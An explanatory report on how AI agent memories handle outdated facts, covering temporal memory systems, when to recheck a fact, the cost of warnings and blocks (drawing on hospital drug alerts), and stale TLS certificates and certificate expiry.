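Zep has done less well in outside tests. On the scenarios by Chao and colleagues, in which a user implies a change without stating it, GPT-4o mini scored 6.0% with Zep and 8.7% without a memory system. The plain model had an advantage, since the researchers shortened its history but always kept the two relevant conversations. Still, Zep didn't help. It marks a fact as out of date only when a model detects a contradiction, and a remark about setting up utilities in Portland doesn't openly contradict "lives in Seattle".

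Chao and colleagues examined a different system, LightMem, to see where this goes wrong. When the new remark arrived, the three closest stored memories included the outdated one in 61% of cases, but LightMem flagged only 3% of those outdated memories as needing an update.

In a newer comparison, reported in *Leto* (Chen and Paracha, 2026), Zep scored 9.4%, the lowest of seven memory systems, on a test of whether an agent follows a preference the user stated earlier. Chen and Paracha work for DigitalOcean and built Leto, which came first on this test, so they have an interest in the result too. Following a preference also has little to do with dates.

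Murshed tested the dates more directly, using Graphiti. Graphiti marks outdated facts, but its default search doesn't use those marks, and it ranked an outdated fact above a current one for 96 of 150 questions. The current fact came first for 35% of questions, compared with 46% for an ordinary similarity search of the same sentences. Ranking unexpired facts first raised Graphiti's figure to 83%. Murshed didn't show the model any dates in this test, whereas the text format in the Zep paper includes them, so a system that follows the paper might do better than Graphiti's default search.

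Other developers have since built similar memories. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026), APEX-MEM adds entries without changing or deleting old ones and resolves conflicts when a question arrives, while TOKI keeps overridden facts in an audit record. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) uses fixed rules instead of a model's judgement to replace old facts, and reports almost no errors from outdated facts. In a test with changing program code, its rules cut the active facts from 60 to 31. In ordinary conversations, all 100 facts stayed active, either because little had changed or because the rules couldn't recognise the changes. Fixed rules probably work better for a supplier file, which has named fields, than for chat.

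### False dates and late arrivals

Wrong dates can cause serious errors in a memory that depends on them. Zep's published instructions tell the model to use the time of the message as the start date for any fact in the present tense. Suppose the memory correctly records that the Danish group has owned Orrin since December 2021. On 4 December 2026, an employee who has just read the old supplier file writes, "Orrin belongs to the Calder family." Zep would date the family's ownership from that day and could record the Danish group's ownership as ending the same day. The memory would then contain a precisely dated sale that never happened. The message is evidence of what the employee believed on 4 December, so its date belongs in the observation field.

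Murshed built simple memories to measure what happens when dates or the order of arrival are unreliable. The table gives the share of questions for which the current version came first.

| How the memory chooses | Dates and order correct | Dates scrambled | Arrival order scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the later-dated of the top two results | 93% | 48% | 93% |
| Overwrites with whatever arrives last | 97% | 97% | 47% |
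| Overwrites only if the new statement has a later date | 97% | 49% | 97% |

Each method relies on one signal and fails when that signal is wrong. Complete scrambling is extreme, but old reports often arrive late, like the paper form from Mill Lane that somebody types in after the clinic has moved in. When an old report arrived last for a quarter of the facts, the memory that overwrites with the latest arrival fell from 97% to 73%, while the one that compares dates stayed at 97%. The mistake is hard to spot because overwriting leaves only the outdated statement, with nothing to contradict it. According to its paper, Zep prioritises newer information in the order of arrival, which could expose it to the same problem.

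### An end date that nobody knows

Between 26 November and 18 December, row 1 of the director table had no end date. This could mean either that the director was still in office or that nobody had reported a change. Many systems treat the two cases as the same. In *TokenMizer* (2026), for example, a fact without an end date counts as currently valid.

An entry with an open end is more accurate if it also includes the observation date. If the supplier form was the last evidence, row 1 would read "director since 3 March 2014, last confirmed 18 November 2019". An agent can then see that the entry is an assumption for the following seven years. Assuming that nothing has changed for that long may be reasonable for a company's name but not for its address. Somebody still has to ask Orrin about the missing end date, because no timestamp can supply it.

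### What summaries and updates do to dates

Dates also disappear when software rewrites text. Zep's output includes a short summary of each person or company. These summaries have no date fields, although the facts beside them do. If a summary describes Orrin as a family firm, the agent can't tell when that was true.

Some updates leave the wrong date on a fact. An older version of Mem0 asks a model whether to add, update or delete a memory. When Qwen2.5 14B made these decisions, Mem0 often marked a memory as updated without changing its text. For 84 of Murshed's 150 questions, the search returned a memory marked as updated that still contained the old value. Updates did rewrite the text with a larger model, GLM-4.6, and adjusted instructions. Neither version of Mem0 that Murshed tested returns the period in which a fact was true.

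Chen and Paracha avoid some of this loss by keeping every conversation and using the extracted facts only as an index. When a fact matches a request, the agent gets the original messages around it, including any qualifications. This takes more space than storing a one-line note, but if a careless summary leaves out a date, the date is still in the original messages.

### The cost of keeping old versions

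In Murshed's data, facts had about two versions each, and keeping the old ones took 995 entries instead of 467. With good matching, accuracy was the same either way, but the extra entries make mistakes reversible. If software mistakes Orrin Valve Services for Orrin and marks a true fact as ended, a memory that keeps old versions can restore the fact, but one that overwrites them cannot.

Storage is cheap for a supplier file, where a director changes every few years, but a stock level that changes every minute would need a limit on how much history is kept. Model calls may cost more than storage. In Murshed's test, Graphiti made almost four calls per statement and took 3.6 hours to process 329 statements on local hardware. When later statements used shortened names, it created 538 entities instead of 445 for the same facts and marked fewer facts as outdated. The system can't use dates to end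 an old fact if the new one is attached to a duplicate of the person.

### Dates that the model ignores

Cheng and colleagues found that even a correct date may do little to improve a model's decisions, as did Nakayashiki. Before the model sees the facts, software can drop those whose valid period has ended or move them down the list. It can also calculate a fact's age and write "last confirmed seven years ago" beside the Calder family's ownership. Whether seven years is too old still depends on how often ownership changes and what the agent is about to do with the record.

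## Deciding when a fact must be checked again

An agent that knows its evidence about Orrin Valve is seven years old still has to decide whether to rely on it. Revalidation means getting new evidence that a recorded fact still holds. It takes time and sometimes money, so nobody can do it for every fact before every action. Whether to revalidate a fact depends on how likely it is to have changed and how serious a mistake would be.

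### The chance that a fact still holds

In the simplest model, called a Poisson process, a fact is equally likely to change at any moment, however long it has already lasted. If facts of one type each change λ times a year on average, the chance that one of them is unchanged t years after the last evidence for it is e^(−λt).

The Moody's data on UK companies, mentioned earlier, give rough rates of change for four fields. For example, a rate of 0.08 a year means about 21% of companies change their address in three years, which fits the figure of more than one in five.

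| Field | Companies that changed it in about three years | λ (changes a year) | Chance that a seven-year-old entry still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered address | More than 20% | 0.08 | 57% |
| Legal status | Nearly 14% | 0.05 | 70% |
| Ultimate ownership | 2.34% | 0.008 | 95% |
| Legal name | 1.9% | 0.006 | 96% |

The entry for Orrin's owners is out of date, because the Calder family sold the company in 2021. Yet these figures give the manufacturer very little reason to worry about that entry, and much more reason to worry about Orrin's address. About 95 of every 100 ownership entries this old are right, and the formula cannot identify the other five.

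Cho and Garcia-Molina (2000), in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, used the same model to work out how much of a copied database is right if someone checks every entry at a regular interval, I. Just after a check, an entry is certain to be right, and the chance then falls until the next check. Its average over the interval is

(1 − e^(−λI)) ÷ (λI).

If the manufacturer checked every address once a year, about 96% would be right at any given time, compared with 77% if it checked them every seven years. To keep 95% right, it would have to check addresses about every 15 months, but ownership only every 13 years.

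Checking entries at regular intervals keeps more of them correct than picking entries to check at random. When entries change as often as someone checks them, regular checks keep 63% of entries correct and random checks keep 50%.

### Why the most changeable facts should not get the most checks

Checking all entries equally often keeps more of them correct than checking each in proportion to how often it changes. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that this holds for any mix of change rates.

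In their example, one entry changes nine times a day, once in each ninth of the day, and another changes once a day. Nobody knows exactly when the changes happen, and there is time for only one check. A midday check of the slow entry has a one-in-two chance of coming after that day's change. If it does, the entry is right for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. A check of the fast entry halfway through one of its intervals has the same chance of coming after that interval's change, but gains only an eighteenth of a day if it does. The expected gain is 1/36 of a day, a ninth as much, because the entry is soon wrong again.

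When a fast-changing entry and a slow-changing one share ten checks a day, giving five to each works better than giving nine to the fast entry and one to the slow entry. The best split is seven and three. If checks are scarce, the best plan may leave out the fastest-changing entries. For example, when five entries change between one and five times a day and share five checks a day, the best plan leaves out the one that changes five times.

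Researchers visited about 720,000 pages on 270 popular websites every day for four months in 1999. They used the results to estimate what share of its copies a search engine would keep up to date if it stored 100 million pages and checked them once a month on average. Checking pages in proportion to how often they change would keep 12% of the copies up to date, checking all pages equally often would keep 57%, and the best schedule would keep 62%.

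The best plan is different if the aim is to limit how long entries stay wrong. In the five-entry example, the entry that changes fastest should then get 1.09 checks a day, and the one that changes slowest should get 0.84.

These results treat every entry as equally important. Cho and Garcia-Molina had only a preliminary answer for entries that differ in importance: an entry twice as important needs more checks, but not necessarily twice as many. A search engine can also stop rechecking a page that changes constantly, but an agent about to promise a customer the last valve in stock needs the current stock level. It should look up such a fact when it needs it instead of storing it.

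### When a check is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a fact is out of date, L the loss from acting on it if it is, and c the cost of a check. An agent that acts without checking loses qL on average. An agent that checks first pays c and avoids the loss. Checking is therefore the cheaper choice when

qL > c.

For a seven-year-old address, q is 43%. If a check takes $20 of somebody's time, the break-even loss is $20 ÷ 0.43, or about $47. Sending a catalogue to the wrong building costs less than that, so the agent may as well send it without checking, but misdirecting a formal notice about a faulty batch could cost thousands, so that address is worth checking first. For an ownership entry of the same age, the break-even loss is about $370.

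Solving the rule for time gives the age at which an entry needs a check, −ln(1 − c/L) ÷ λ. With a $20 check, the results are:

| Loss from a mistake | Check the address after | Check the ownership after |
|---|---|---|
| $20 or less | Never | Never |
| $100 | 2.8 years | 28 years |
| $500 | 6 months | 5 years |
| $10,000 | 9 days | 3 months |

The expiry date on Orrin's address has to depend on what the agent is about to do, because no single date would suit every use.

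### Unreliable checks, unknown losses and delay

The rule assumes that the check is reliable, that the organisation knows the loss, and that waiting costs nothing.

If a check detects only half of all outdated addresses, it prevents half the loss, and the break-even figure doubles to about $93. A check of the UK register on 4 December would miss Orrin's change of director entirely, because the register still lists Ruth Calder. A check can also reject a true fact, for instance if the software looks up Orrin Valve Services by mistake. If a check detects a share s of outdated facts and wrongly rejects a share f of true ones, and each wrong rejection costs G, the check is worthwhile when qsL > c + (1 − q)fG.

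When the loss is uncertain, L should be the average loss over all possible outcomes, including rare disasters. Suppose a misdirected letter costs $50 in 99 cases out of 100 and $20,000 in the remaining case, where it makes Orrin miss a deadline. The average is about $250, five times the usual loss. An organisation that bases L only on its typical mistakes will therefore check too rarely.

Checking a fact again takes time, and in fast tasks that delay can outweigh every other consideration. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer screen. The model Qwen3.8-27B had to click on a slowly drifting balloon. It hit the balloon in every trial when it kept to its original action, but missed every time when it looked at the screen again and reconsidered, because the balloon had moved in the meantime. A small program that updated only the coordinates of the click,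 without running the model again, succeeded every time. For a payment, the equivalent would be to refresh the account number just before sending the money, though that would not help if the agent shouldn't be paying at all.

*When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports that an extra look lowered an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points when the agent's information was current and raised it by 13 points when the information was two steps old. The extra look still produced a gain of 10 points when the agent couldn't see the result, so fresher information can't explain the whole benefit.

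### When the agent can leave a fact unused

The basic rule also assumes that the agent would use the fact without a check. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) considers an agent that can decline to use a doubtful fact. If acting on a true fact gains g, a check is worth the smaller of qL and (1 − q)g. The check prevents an expected loss of qL if the agent would otherwise have used the fact, and recovers an expected gain of (1 − q)g if the agent would otherwise have dropped it.

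Suppose the agent gains $50 by acting on a correct fact and loses $100 by acting on an outdated one. A $20 check is then worthwhile only when q, the chance that the fact is outdated, is between 20% and 60%. Below 20% the agent should use the fact without checking, and above 60% it should drop the fact. These thresholds assume that the check shows only whether the fact is still correct. If a phone call to Orrin would also supply the new address, the call is worth making even when the old address is almost certainly wrong.

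Wu and colleagues tested their method in a simulated world where an agent based on a small model, Qwen3-8B, carried out tasks using 26 facts it had received at the start. Some of these facts changed without notice. Without checks, the agent succeeded on 86% of steps that relied on a fact that still held, and on 6% once the fact had changed. The table compares several ways of using at most 12 checks per 100 steps.

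| Method | Success on all relevant steps |
|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% |
| No checks, but software removes every outdated fact | 53.8% |
| Random checks | 60.8% |
| Checks on a fixed schedule | 61.4% |
| Checks whenever there is any doubt | 61.9% |
| ERRAND | 71.9% |

The second row is surprising because that software could identify exactly which facts were out of date, as no real system can, but removing an old fact doesn't supply the new one.

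When the researchers lifted the limit, the agent that checked at any doubt spent 71% of its steps on checks and still did worse than ERRAND had with the limit. ERRAND spent only 11%. It saves effort partly by learning from ordinary work. After a successful delivery, for example, the address doesn't need a separate check. ERRAND depends heavily on good estimates of q, and poor ones lowered its success by 13 points. The researchers designed both the method and the main simulated world, so ERRAND's advantage could be smaller in a real supplier file.

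### Five revalidation triggers

Few organisations will calculate q for every letter. They can instead set revalidation triggers, which are conditions that require a fact to be checked again before anyone uses it.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Age, with a limit for each type of fact | Orrin's address is more than a year old | Somebody has to estimate how fast each type changes |
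| An event in the world | Orrin files a document at Companies House | Many changes produce no signal |
| A contradiction between sources | An invoice gives an address in Bradford | Copies agree even when they are wrong |
| A consequential or irreversible action | The agent is about to pay into a new bank account | Somebody has to list such actions in advance |
| Time since the last check | A manager took three days to approve a payment | Most waits are harmless |

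Age limits have to differ widely between types of fact. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (Karhade, 2026) tracked 11,157 statements from 107 Wikipedia articles. The opening sentence of an article typically lasted 43 days before somebody changed it, while an entry in the box of key facts lasted about ten years. Many of those edits probably only improved the wording, so the figures overstate how quickly the facts changed.

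Setting the same age limit for every fact can be worse than setting none. Karhade used artificial data to test ways of ranking facts in a search, scoring each method from 0 to 1. Ignoring age scored 0.274. Lowering every fact's rank with age at the same rate scored 0.015, because old facts that were still true ended up too low in the results. Adapting the rate to the type of fact and its subject raised the score to 0.260, still no better on this measure than ignoring age.

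A signal that a fact has changed can be more informative than the fact's age, but many signals are false alarms. Websites, for example, can publish a sitemap, a file that lists changed pages for search engines. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* that, in one large data set, fewer than one in five of these signals came with a real change, and fewer than half of real changes came with a signal. One reason for the false alarms is that a website may signal a change too minor to matter to a search engine, such as a corrected typo.

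Busa-Fekete and colleagues combine age and signals in one formula. The chance that a copy is still right is

e^(−αt) × pⁿ,

where α is the rate of changes that produce no signal, p is the share of signals that are false alarms, and n is the number of signals since the last check. Suppose addresses change at a rate of 0.08 a year, half of the changes produce a signal, and four signals in five are false. After seven years without a signal, an address has a 76% chance of being right, compared with 57% on age alone. One signal lowers this to 60%, and a second to 48%. The absence of signals is therefore evidence too, provided that somebody was monitoring them.

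The same idea can work inside an agent. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) proposes software that links each tool result in the model's input to its source and updates the text when it detects that the source has changed.

An agent can easily notice a contradiction because it already has both statements. Unless they describe different periods or different companies, at least one of them needs checking, but the agent can't tell which from the contradiction alone. An invoice from Bradford that conflicts with a company's recorded address could be newer evidence, or it could come from another firm with a similar name.

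Before a consequential action, the decision to recheck a fact shouldn't depend on the model's confidence. In the tests by Nakayashiki described earlier, models looked up the record behind an outdated warning in only about 20% of runs, compared with 67% when the same note left out the warning. The firm wording apparently made them less likely to check. A rule in the surrounding software, such as "confirm the address before any formal notice", works regardless of how the note is worded.

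The last trigger is the time since the last check. It counts from the last attempt, while age counts from the last evidence, so the two differ when an attempt fails. If nobody at Orrin answers the phone on Tuesday, the evidence is still seven years old, but calling again every ten minutes is pointless. The trigger therefore needs both a minimum and a maximum gap between checks. The maximum lets the agent catch facts that changed while it waited for an approval.

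### How web browsers decide when to ask again

Browsers keep copies of web pages in a cache and have to decide when to ask the website for a new one. The RFC Editor's *RFC 9111* sets the rules for caching in HTTP, the protocol that browsers and websites use to exchange pages. It defines a copy as "stale" once it has passed its permitted age, even if it is still correct.

| HTTP rule | How it works | Equivalent for a supplier file |
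|---|---|---|
| max-age | The website sets how many seconds a copy may serve | A limit of one year for addresses |
| Age | The cache counts from when the original website produced or confirmed the page, including time in other caches | An observation date that survives copying |
| Conditional request | The cache sends the date or version of its copy, and the website returns the page only if it has changed | "Is Mill Lane still your registered office?" |
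| min-fresh and max-stale | The browser asks for a fresher copy than usual, or accepts an older one | A stricter limit for a legal notice than for a catalogue |
| must-revalidate | Once a copy passes its limit, the cache must confirm it with the website or return an error | No payment until someone confirms the account |

When a cache sends a conditional request for a page that has not changed, the website replies with the code 304, and the cache can treat its copy as fresh again. This counts as revalidation because the answer comes from the source, unlike the "no change" tick on Orrin's entry.

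The HTTP caching standard reserves the must-revalidate directive for cases where failing to check could cause incorrect operation, such as "a silently unexecuted financial transaction". The directive has to be used selectively because it stops work whenever the source is unreachable.

A cache must also discard its copy of a page after it passes on a successful request to change that page. An agent that has just edited Orrin's entry should likewise read the entry again before using it.

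If a website sets no age limit, a cache can set its own, typically a tenth of the time since the page last changed. If the page has not changed for 100 days, the cache can reuse its copy for another ten. This rule assumes that facts become more stable the longer they last, whereas the simple model assumes a constant rate of change. Karhade found this increasing stability in every group of Wikipedia statements that changed at all, and in nine of ten groups of simulated patient data. The exception was chemotherapy drugs, which patients take in courses with a planned end.

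Part of the pattern may come from grouping subjects that change at different rates. Companies that move frequently have mostly moved already, so those still at their old address are mostly ones that rarely move. Whatever the cause, it is safer to assume that an owner of thirty years is still the owner than to assume the same of an owner of six months, even if the evidence for both is equally old.

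In the HTTP model, a 304 code confirms only that the website's page is unchanged. The page may itself be out of date, like the register's entry for Orrin's director. The model also relies on the website to set an age limit for its own pages, but nobody at Orrin wrote one on the 2019 supplier form. Fixed limits also work poorly for facts that change very quickly. In *Revisiting Cache Freshness for Emerging Real-Time Applications*, Mao, Iyer and colleagues (2024) consider them impractical for real-time applications.

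### Why the second source must be independent

A second source that agrees with the first may have copied it, as happened with Rahinah Ibrahim's watchlist entry. *Truth Discovery and Copying Detection in a Dynamic World* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) studied copying between sources using 12 websites that listed restaurants in Manhattan.

The researchers collected the listings once a week for eight weeks. Of the restaurants, 467 had been marked as closed or dropped by at least one site. The researchers phoned all 467 and found that 280 had really closed. Google Maps still listed 228 of those.

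To detect copying, they looked for sites that often made the same changes as another site, but later, while allowing for sites that were independent but slow. They found signs of copying in 12 of the 66 pairs of sites. One site, FoodBuzz, added restaurants after they had closed, so it had probably taken them from another source's old list.

| Rule for deciding that a restaurant had closed | Reported closures that were real | Real closures found |
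|---|---|---|
| Any site dropped it | 60% | 100% |
| At least two sites dropped it | 94% | 34% |
| The sites voted | 70% | 93% |
| Software weighted sites by coverage, accuracy and speed | 83% | 88% |
| Software also discounted copying | 86% | 87% |

Requiring a second site to confirm a closure missed two-thirds of real closures. Discounting copies raised the share of correct reports by only three points, and weighting the sites by quality helped much more. Copying matters more when it is common. In simulated data with 80 copying sources, the full method, which also allowed for delays in publishing, had 69% less error than voting.

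Old news can spread in the same way. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, by Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, gives the example of a false report, spread across several sources, that United Airlines had gone bankrupt a second time. The airline had filed only once, in 2002.

Two sources can also share an error when neither copied the other. Typing errors are random, so two clerks rarely make the same one, but an outdated fact was once true, so everyone who recorded it at the time has the same value. If two business directories each sent someone to Mill Lane in 2019, their agreement shows that Orrin was there in 2019, not that it is still there. A second source is therefore useful only if it is independent and has a later observation date.

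For Orrin's ownership, the Danish group's latest annual report would meet both conditions. A commercial database that copies its data from Companies House would not be independent of the register, however recent the copy.

### Guessed rates and clustered changes

One objection to all these formulas is that the change rates are guesses. Cho and Garcia-Molina had to assume a rate of one change a year for pages that didn't change during their four-month study. *An Adaptive Model for Optimizing Performance of an Incremental*, another early paper on web crawling, notes that such studies had confirmed the assumption of a constant change rate only within the limits of their data.

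An agent can fail much more often if its checking schedule is based on wrong estimates of how often facts change. When Wu and colleagues gave an agent a schedule based on published rates, it succeeded on 68.3% of steps at first, but this fell to 46.7% when facts changed at different rates. ERRAND, which updates its estimates as evidence comes in, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

For a single decision, however, a rough rate is often good enough. If addresses really change at 0.04 a year, the break-even loss for a seven-year-old address is $82, and at 0.16 a year it is $30. In both cases, the agent should send the catalogue without checking the address, but check it before sending the formal notice. A more precise rate matters only when the possible loss is close to the break-even figure.

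Changes also cluster in a small share of entries. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the official registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets agents find and call outside tools. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If changes had been spread at random, 36% of entries would have changed within 30 days. Only 12% did, because the same entries kept changing. The most active 5% produced 61% of all changes, and about three-quarters did not change in 89 days.

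An organisation that divides the number of changes by the number of entries can therefore greatly overestimate how much of its database is out of date. The Moody's figures avoid this mistake because they count each changed company only once.

Checking the most active entries first worked poorly as a response to clustering. When Bharti ranked entries by past changes, the top 5% included only about 20% of the existing entries whose descriptions changed in the next period, mainly because few entries had any history of such changes. Roughly half of the changed descriptions belonged to new entries, which had no history to rank. Bharti instead recommends checking an entry whenever a digital fingerprint of its text changes, and regularly checking the whole registry.

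Changes to a single company can cluster too. Orrin moved its office and replaced its director within about two weeks, and the sale of a company often leads to new bank details and contacts. A change in one field is a good reason to check the others, even if each is within its age limit.

### Hidden changes and overloaded sources

Some entities have a reason to hide changes. A company that has passed to a sanctioned owner may keep giving the old owner's name, and then neither the public register nor a phone call will reveal the sale. The recorded change rate for such companies will be too low, and a lack of signals isn't evidence that nothing has changed. A rule that relies on the company's own answers therefore fails in the cases with the largest losses, so the check has to use evidence that the company doesn't control, such as a bank's records or a site visit. Other entities can't report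 changes, such as a closed restaurant with no staff left to update its listings.

Checking also creates work for the source. Busa-Fekete and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 53% of the traffic from major search engines' crawlers goes to pages that have not changed. Cho and Garcia-Molina warned that website administrators sometimes block crawlers that visit too often, and then the copy can't be refreshed. Companies House limits how many automated requests each user can make, and conditional requests could reduce the work each request creates.

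A small firm has no such system. If 200 customers each had an agent that rang Orrin once a month to ask who owns the firm, the office would get 2,400 calls a year about a fact that has changed once since 2019. Its staff would soon stop answering, and the customers would lose their best source.

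## Warning, blocking or asking a person when a fact is too old

Suppose the manufacturer's agent has to pay £20,000 today to Tarn Castings, a fictional foundry the company last used in 2019. The bank details on file date from that job, and nobody at Tarn is answering the phone. The agent has detected that the details are old but can't confirm them in time.

### Four responses and their costs

| Response | What the agent does | Cost if the old details are right | Cost if they are wrong |
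|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed with a warning | Pays, and flags the payment as based on 2019 details | A few seconds of a manager's attention, and less attention for the next warning | Possibly the whole £20,000 |
| Take a smaller or reversible action | Pays £1,000 now and the rest when Tarn confirms that it arrived | An extra transfer, with most of the money late | Up to £1,000 |
| Block | Pays nothing until someone confirms the account | All the money is late | Delay only |
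| Hand over to a person | Asks an employee to decide | The employee's time and the wait | Depends on what the employee can find out |

Anyone can ignore a warning, but a blocking check stops an action until somebody approves it. Most old facts are still right, so an organisation will face the problems in the third column far more often than those in the fourth.

Let q be the chance that the details are wrong, L the loss from paying the wrong account, and D the cost of delaying a correct payment. Blocking is cheaper than paying when

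qL > (1 − q)D.

This rule is like the earlier one for rechecking a fact, but it uses the cost of delay instead of the cost of a check. If q is 2% and a delay costs £100, paying Tarn risks an average loss of £400 and blocking costs £98, so the agent should block. If the bank could recover 90% of a misdirected payment, the average loss would be only £40, and the agent should pay even though the details are just as doubtful.

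### How doctors respond to drug warnings

The best evidence on warnings comes from hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, software checks it against the patient's record and shows an alert if it finds a problem, such as an allergy or an interaction with another drug. The doctor can usually override the alert and order the drug anyway. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts.

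Many of those overrides were sensible. Reviewers who later read the patients' charts judged between 29% and 100% of them appropriate, depending on the study. The results also varied by type of alert. Overrides of allergy alerts were mostly appropriate, but for alerts about kidney function the figure was as low as 12% in one study. Even among the 62 doctors and other prescribers who overrode the most drug interaction alerts at one group of practices, reviewers agreed with 68% of the overrides they sampled, according to *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*

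Inappropriately overriding a warning can be dangerous. Poly and colleagues describe an intensive care study with 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. The study was observational, so some of the difference may come from how ill the patients were.

In *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026) examined all 101,492 allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9% of the alerts, and 98.5% even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening.

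Old or overly broad allergy entries probably caused many of these alerts. In 52% of cases, the patient had already received the same drug with the allergy on record. Yet prescribers chose "Allergy information not correct" as the reason for only about 0.4% of overrides. Doctors at the hospital told the researchers they often pick a meaningless reason, such as the default option. A doctor who does this leaves the allergy entry unchanged, so the next order for the drug can set off the same alert.

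Doctors have little time to do more than close a pop-up alert. At one large health system, 53,106 of these alerts a month took about 71 hours of staff time, according to *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*. That is about five seconds per alert, which is too short to ask a patient about an allergy.

### Fewer alerts and harder stops

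Making alerts more relevant can reduce the burden on the people who receive them. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, from the US government's Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a comparison of two commercial systems on the same patients. The system that used more of each patient's record produced 93% fewer alerts and caught more of the real problems. AHRQ gives a moderate rating to the evidence that improved or targeted alerts reduce errors and injuries.

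Doctors are also more likely to drop an order when an alert blocks it than when it only warns them. In a randomised trial at two Philadelphia hospitals, some doctors who ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with a particular antibiotic had to phone the pharmacy before they could continue, while others saw an ordinary pop-up, HCPLive reported. About 57% of the phone-call alerts led the doctor to drop the order for at least ten minutes, compared with 13.5% of the pop-ups. But a university review board ended the trial after six months because there were delays in giving four patients in the phone-call group a drug they needed. Penn Medicine said none of them was harmed.

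Another hospital made doctors phone the laboratory before repeating a test unnecessarily soon. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* reports that they phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and that the hospital saved $183,586 over two years, not counting the doctors' time. A duplicate blood test is rarely urgent, so this block had less potential for harm than the one on warfarin.

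Doctors may also accept a hard stop more readily if they rarely see one. In the warfarin trial, about 4% of prescriptions for either drug set off an alert. At two Saudi hospitals, inpatient orders produced 323 alerts for every 100 drugs. Across all patients there, staff overrode 95% of alerts and gave no reason for 38%, according to *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*.

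An agent should flag only the facts that its current action depends on, and interrupt a person only if a mistake would be serious. If it flags every old field in a supplier file, its warnings may become like the false alerts in sanctions screening, or the warnings that commanders reportedly bypassed before the Minab strike. Sending the warnings to the model instead of a person would not solve this, because reminders did little to change what agents checked in several of the tests described earlier.

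### When the check itself fails

Web browsers have to decide what to do when they can't complete a check. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement from a certificate authority that links the site's name to a cryptographic key. *Stale TLS Certificates* (Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues, 2023) treats certificates as cached records that can go stale. Someone who sells a web address, for example, still holds the key to a certificate that browsers accept, and could impersonate the new owner's site. This and two similar situations affect more than 15,000 new addresses a day, although the researchers could not measure how often anyone exploits them.

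An authority can revoke a certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check each certificate with the authority, but accepted it if they got no response. Accepting the certificate in that case is called soft-fail, and rejecting it is called hard-fail.

Browser makers had practical reasons for soft-fail, which accepts a certificate when the revocation check gets no answer. Hotel Wi-Fi often blocks these checks until the guest logs in, on a page whose own certificate may need checking. With hard-fail, which rejects the certificate instead, an attacker could take many websites offline by overloading one certificate authority's servers. If only one browser had adopted hard-fail, its users might have switched to a less strict one, according to Dark Reading's *Solving The SSL Certificate-Revocation Checking Shortfall*.

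An attacker who can intercept a connection to a website can usually also block the browser's query about whether the site's certificate has been revoked. Under "soft-fail", the browser accepts the certificate if it gets no answer. A Chrome engineer's blog post, ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), compares this to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". Chrome soon stopped making most of these queries. According to Feisty Duck, Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, was still answering about 12 billion of them a day before it announced in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* that it would close the service in August 2025.

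Soft-fail does help in some situations. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives the example of a signed program that arrives by email, because someone who can send an email usually can't block the recipient's revocation queries. So it matters whether the cause of the bad record can also make the check fail. Maintenance on a bank's account-checking service has nothing to do with Tarn, but a disconnected phone number is a sign that Tarn's old details are wrong. An agent should therefore store why a check failed, and become more cautious when the reason suggests the details have changed.

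### Certificates that expire by default

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common rules, voted to make certificates expire much sooner. According to CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025), 25 authorities voted in favour and five abstained, while Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. DigiCert, a certificate authority, lists the stages:

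| Certificates issued from | Maximum lifetime |
|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days |

Revoking a certificate works only if somebody notices a change, the certificate authority acts on it and the browser receives the update. If any of these steps fails, browsers keep accepting the certificate. Expiry doesn't depend on these steps, because a certificate stops working unless somebody renews it.

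A new certificate can still be based on old evidence, just as a new review date can. The CA/Browser Forum therefore also cut how long an authority may reuse its check that the applicant controls the web address, from 398 days to 10. From March 2029, the maximum age of that check when the certificate expires will be 57 days, down from 796 under the old limits.

Shorter certificate lifetimes reduce the problem but don't remove it. Ma and colleagues simulated a 90-day limit and found 42% to 70% fewer stale certificates under optimistic assumptions. Some addresses will still change owners the day after renewal, so revocation remains useful for known problems.

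Expiry by default also makes every website depend on prompt renewal. Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days* advises against renewing by hand and suggests renewing about two-thirds of the way through a certificate's life. That leaves 15 days to fix a failed renewal of a 45-day certificate. For the 160-hour certificates in Let's Encrypt's *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, the same schedule leaves about 53 hours. Encryption Consulting reports that Let's Encrypt briefly stopped issuing certificates on 8 May 2026. A three-day stoppage would have been a serious problem for sites using the 160-hour certificates.

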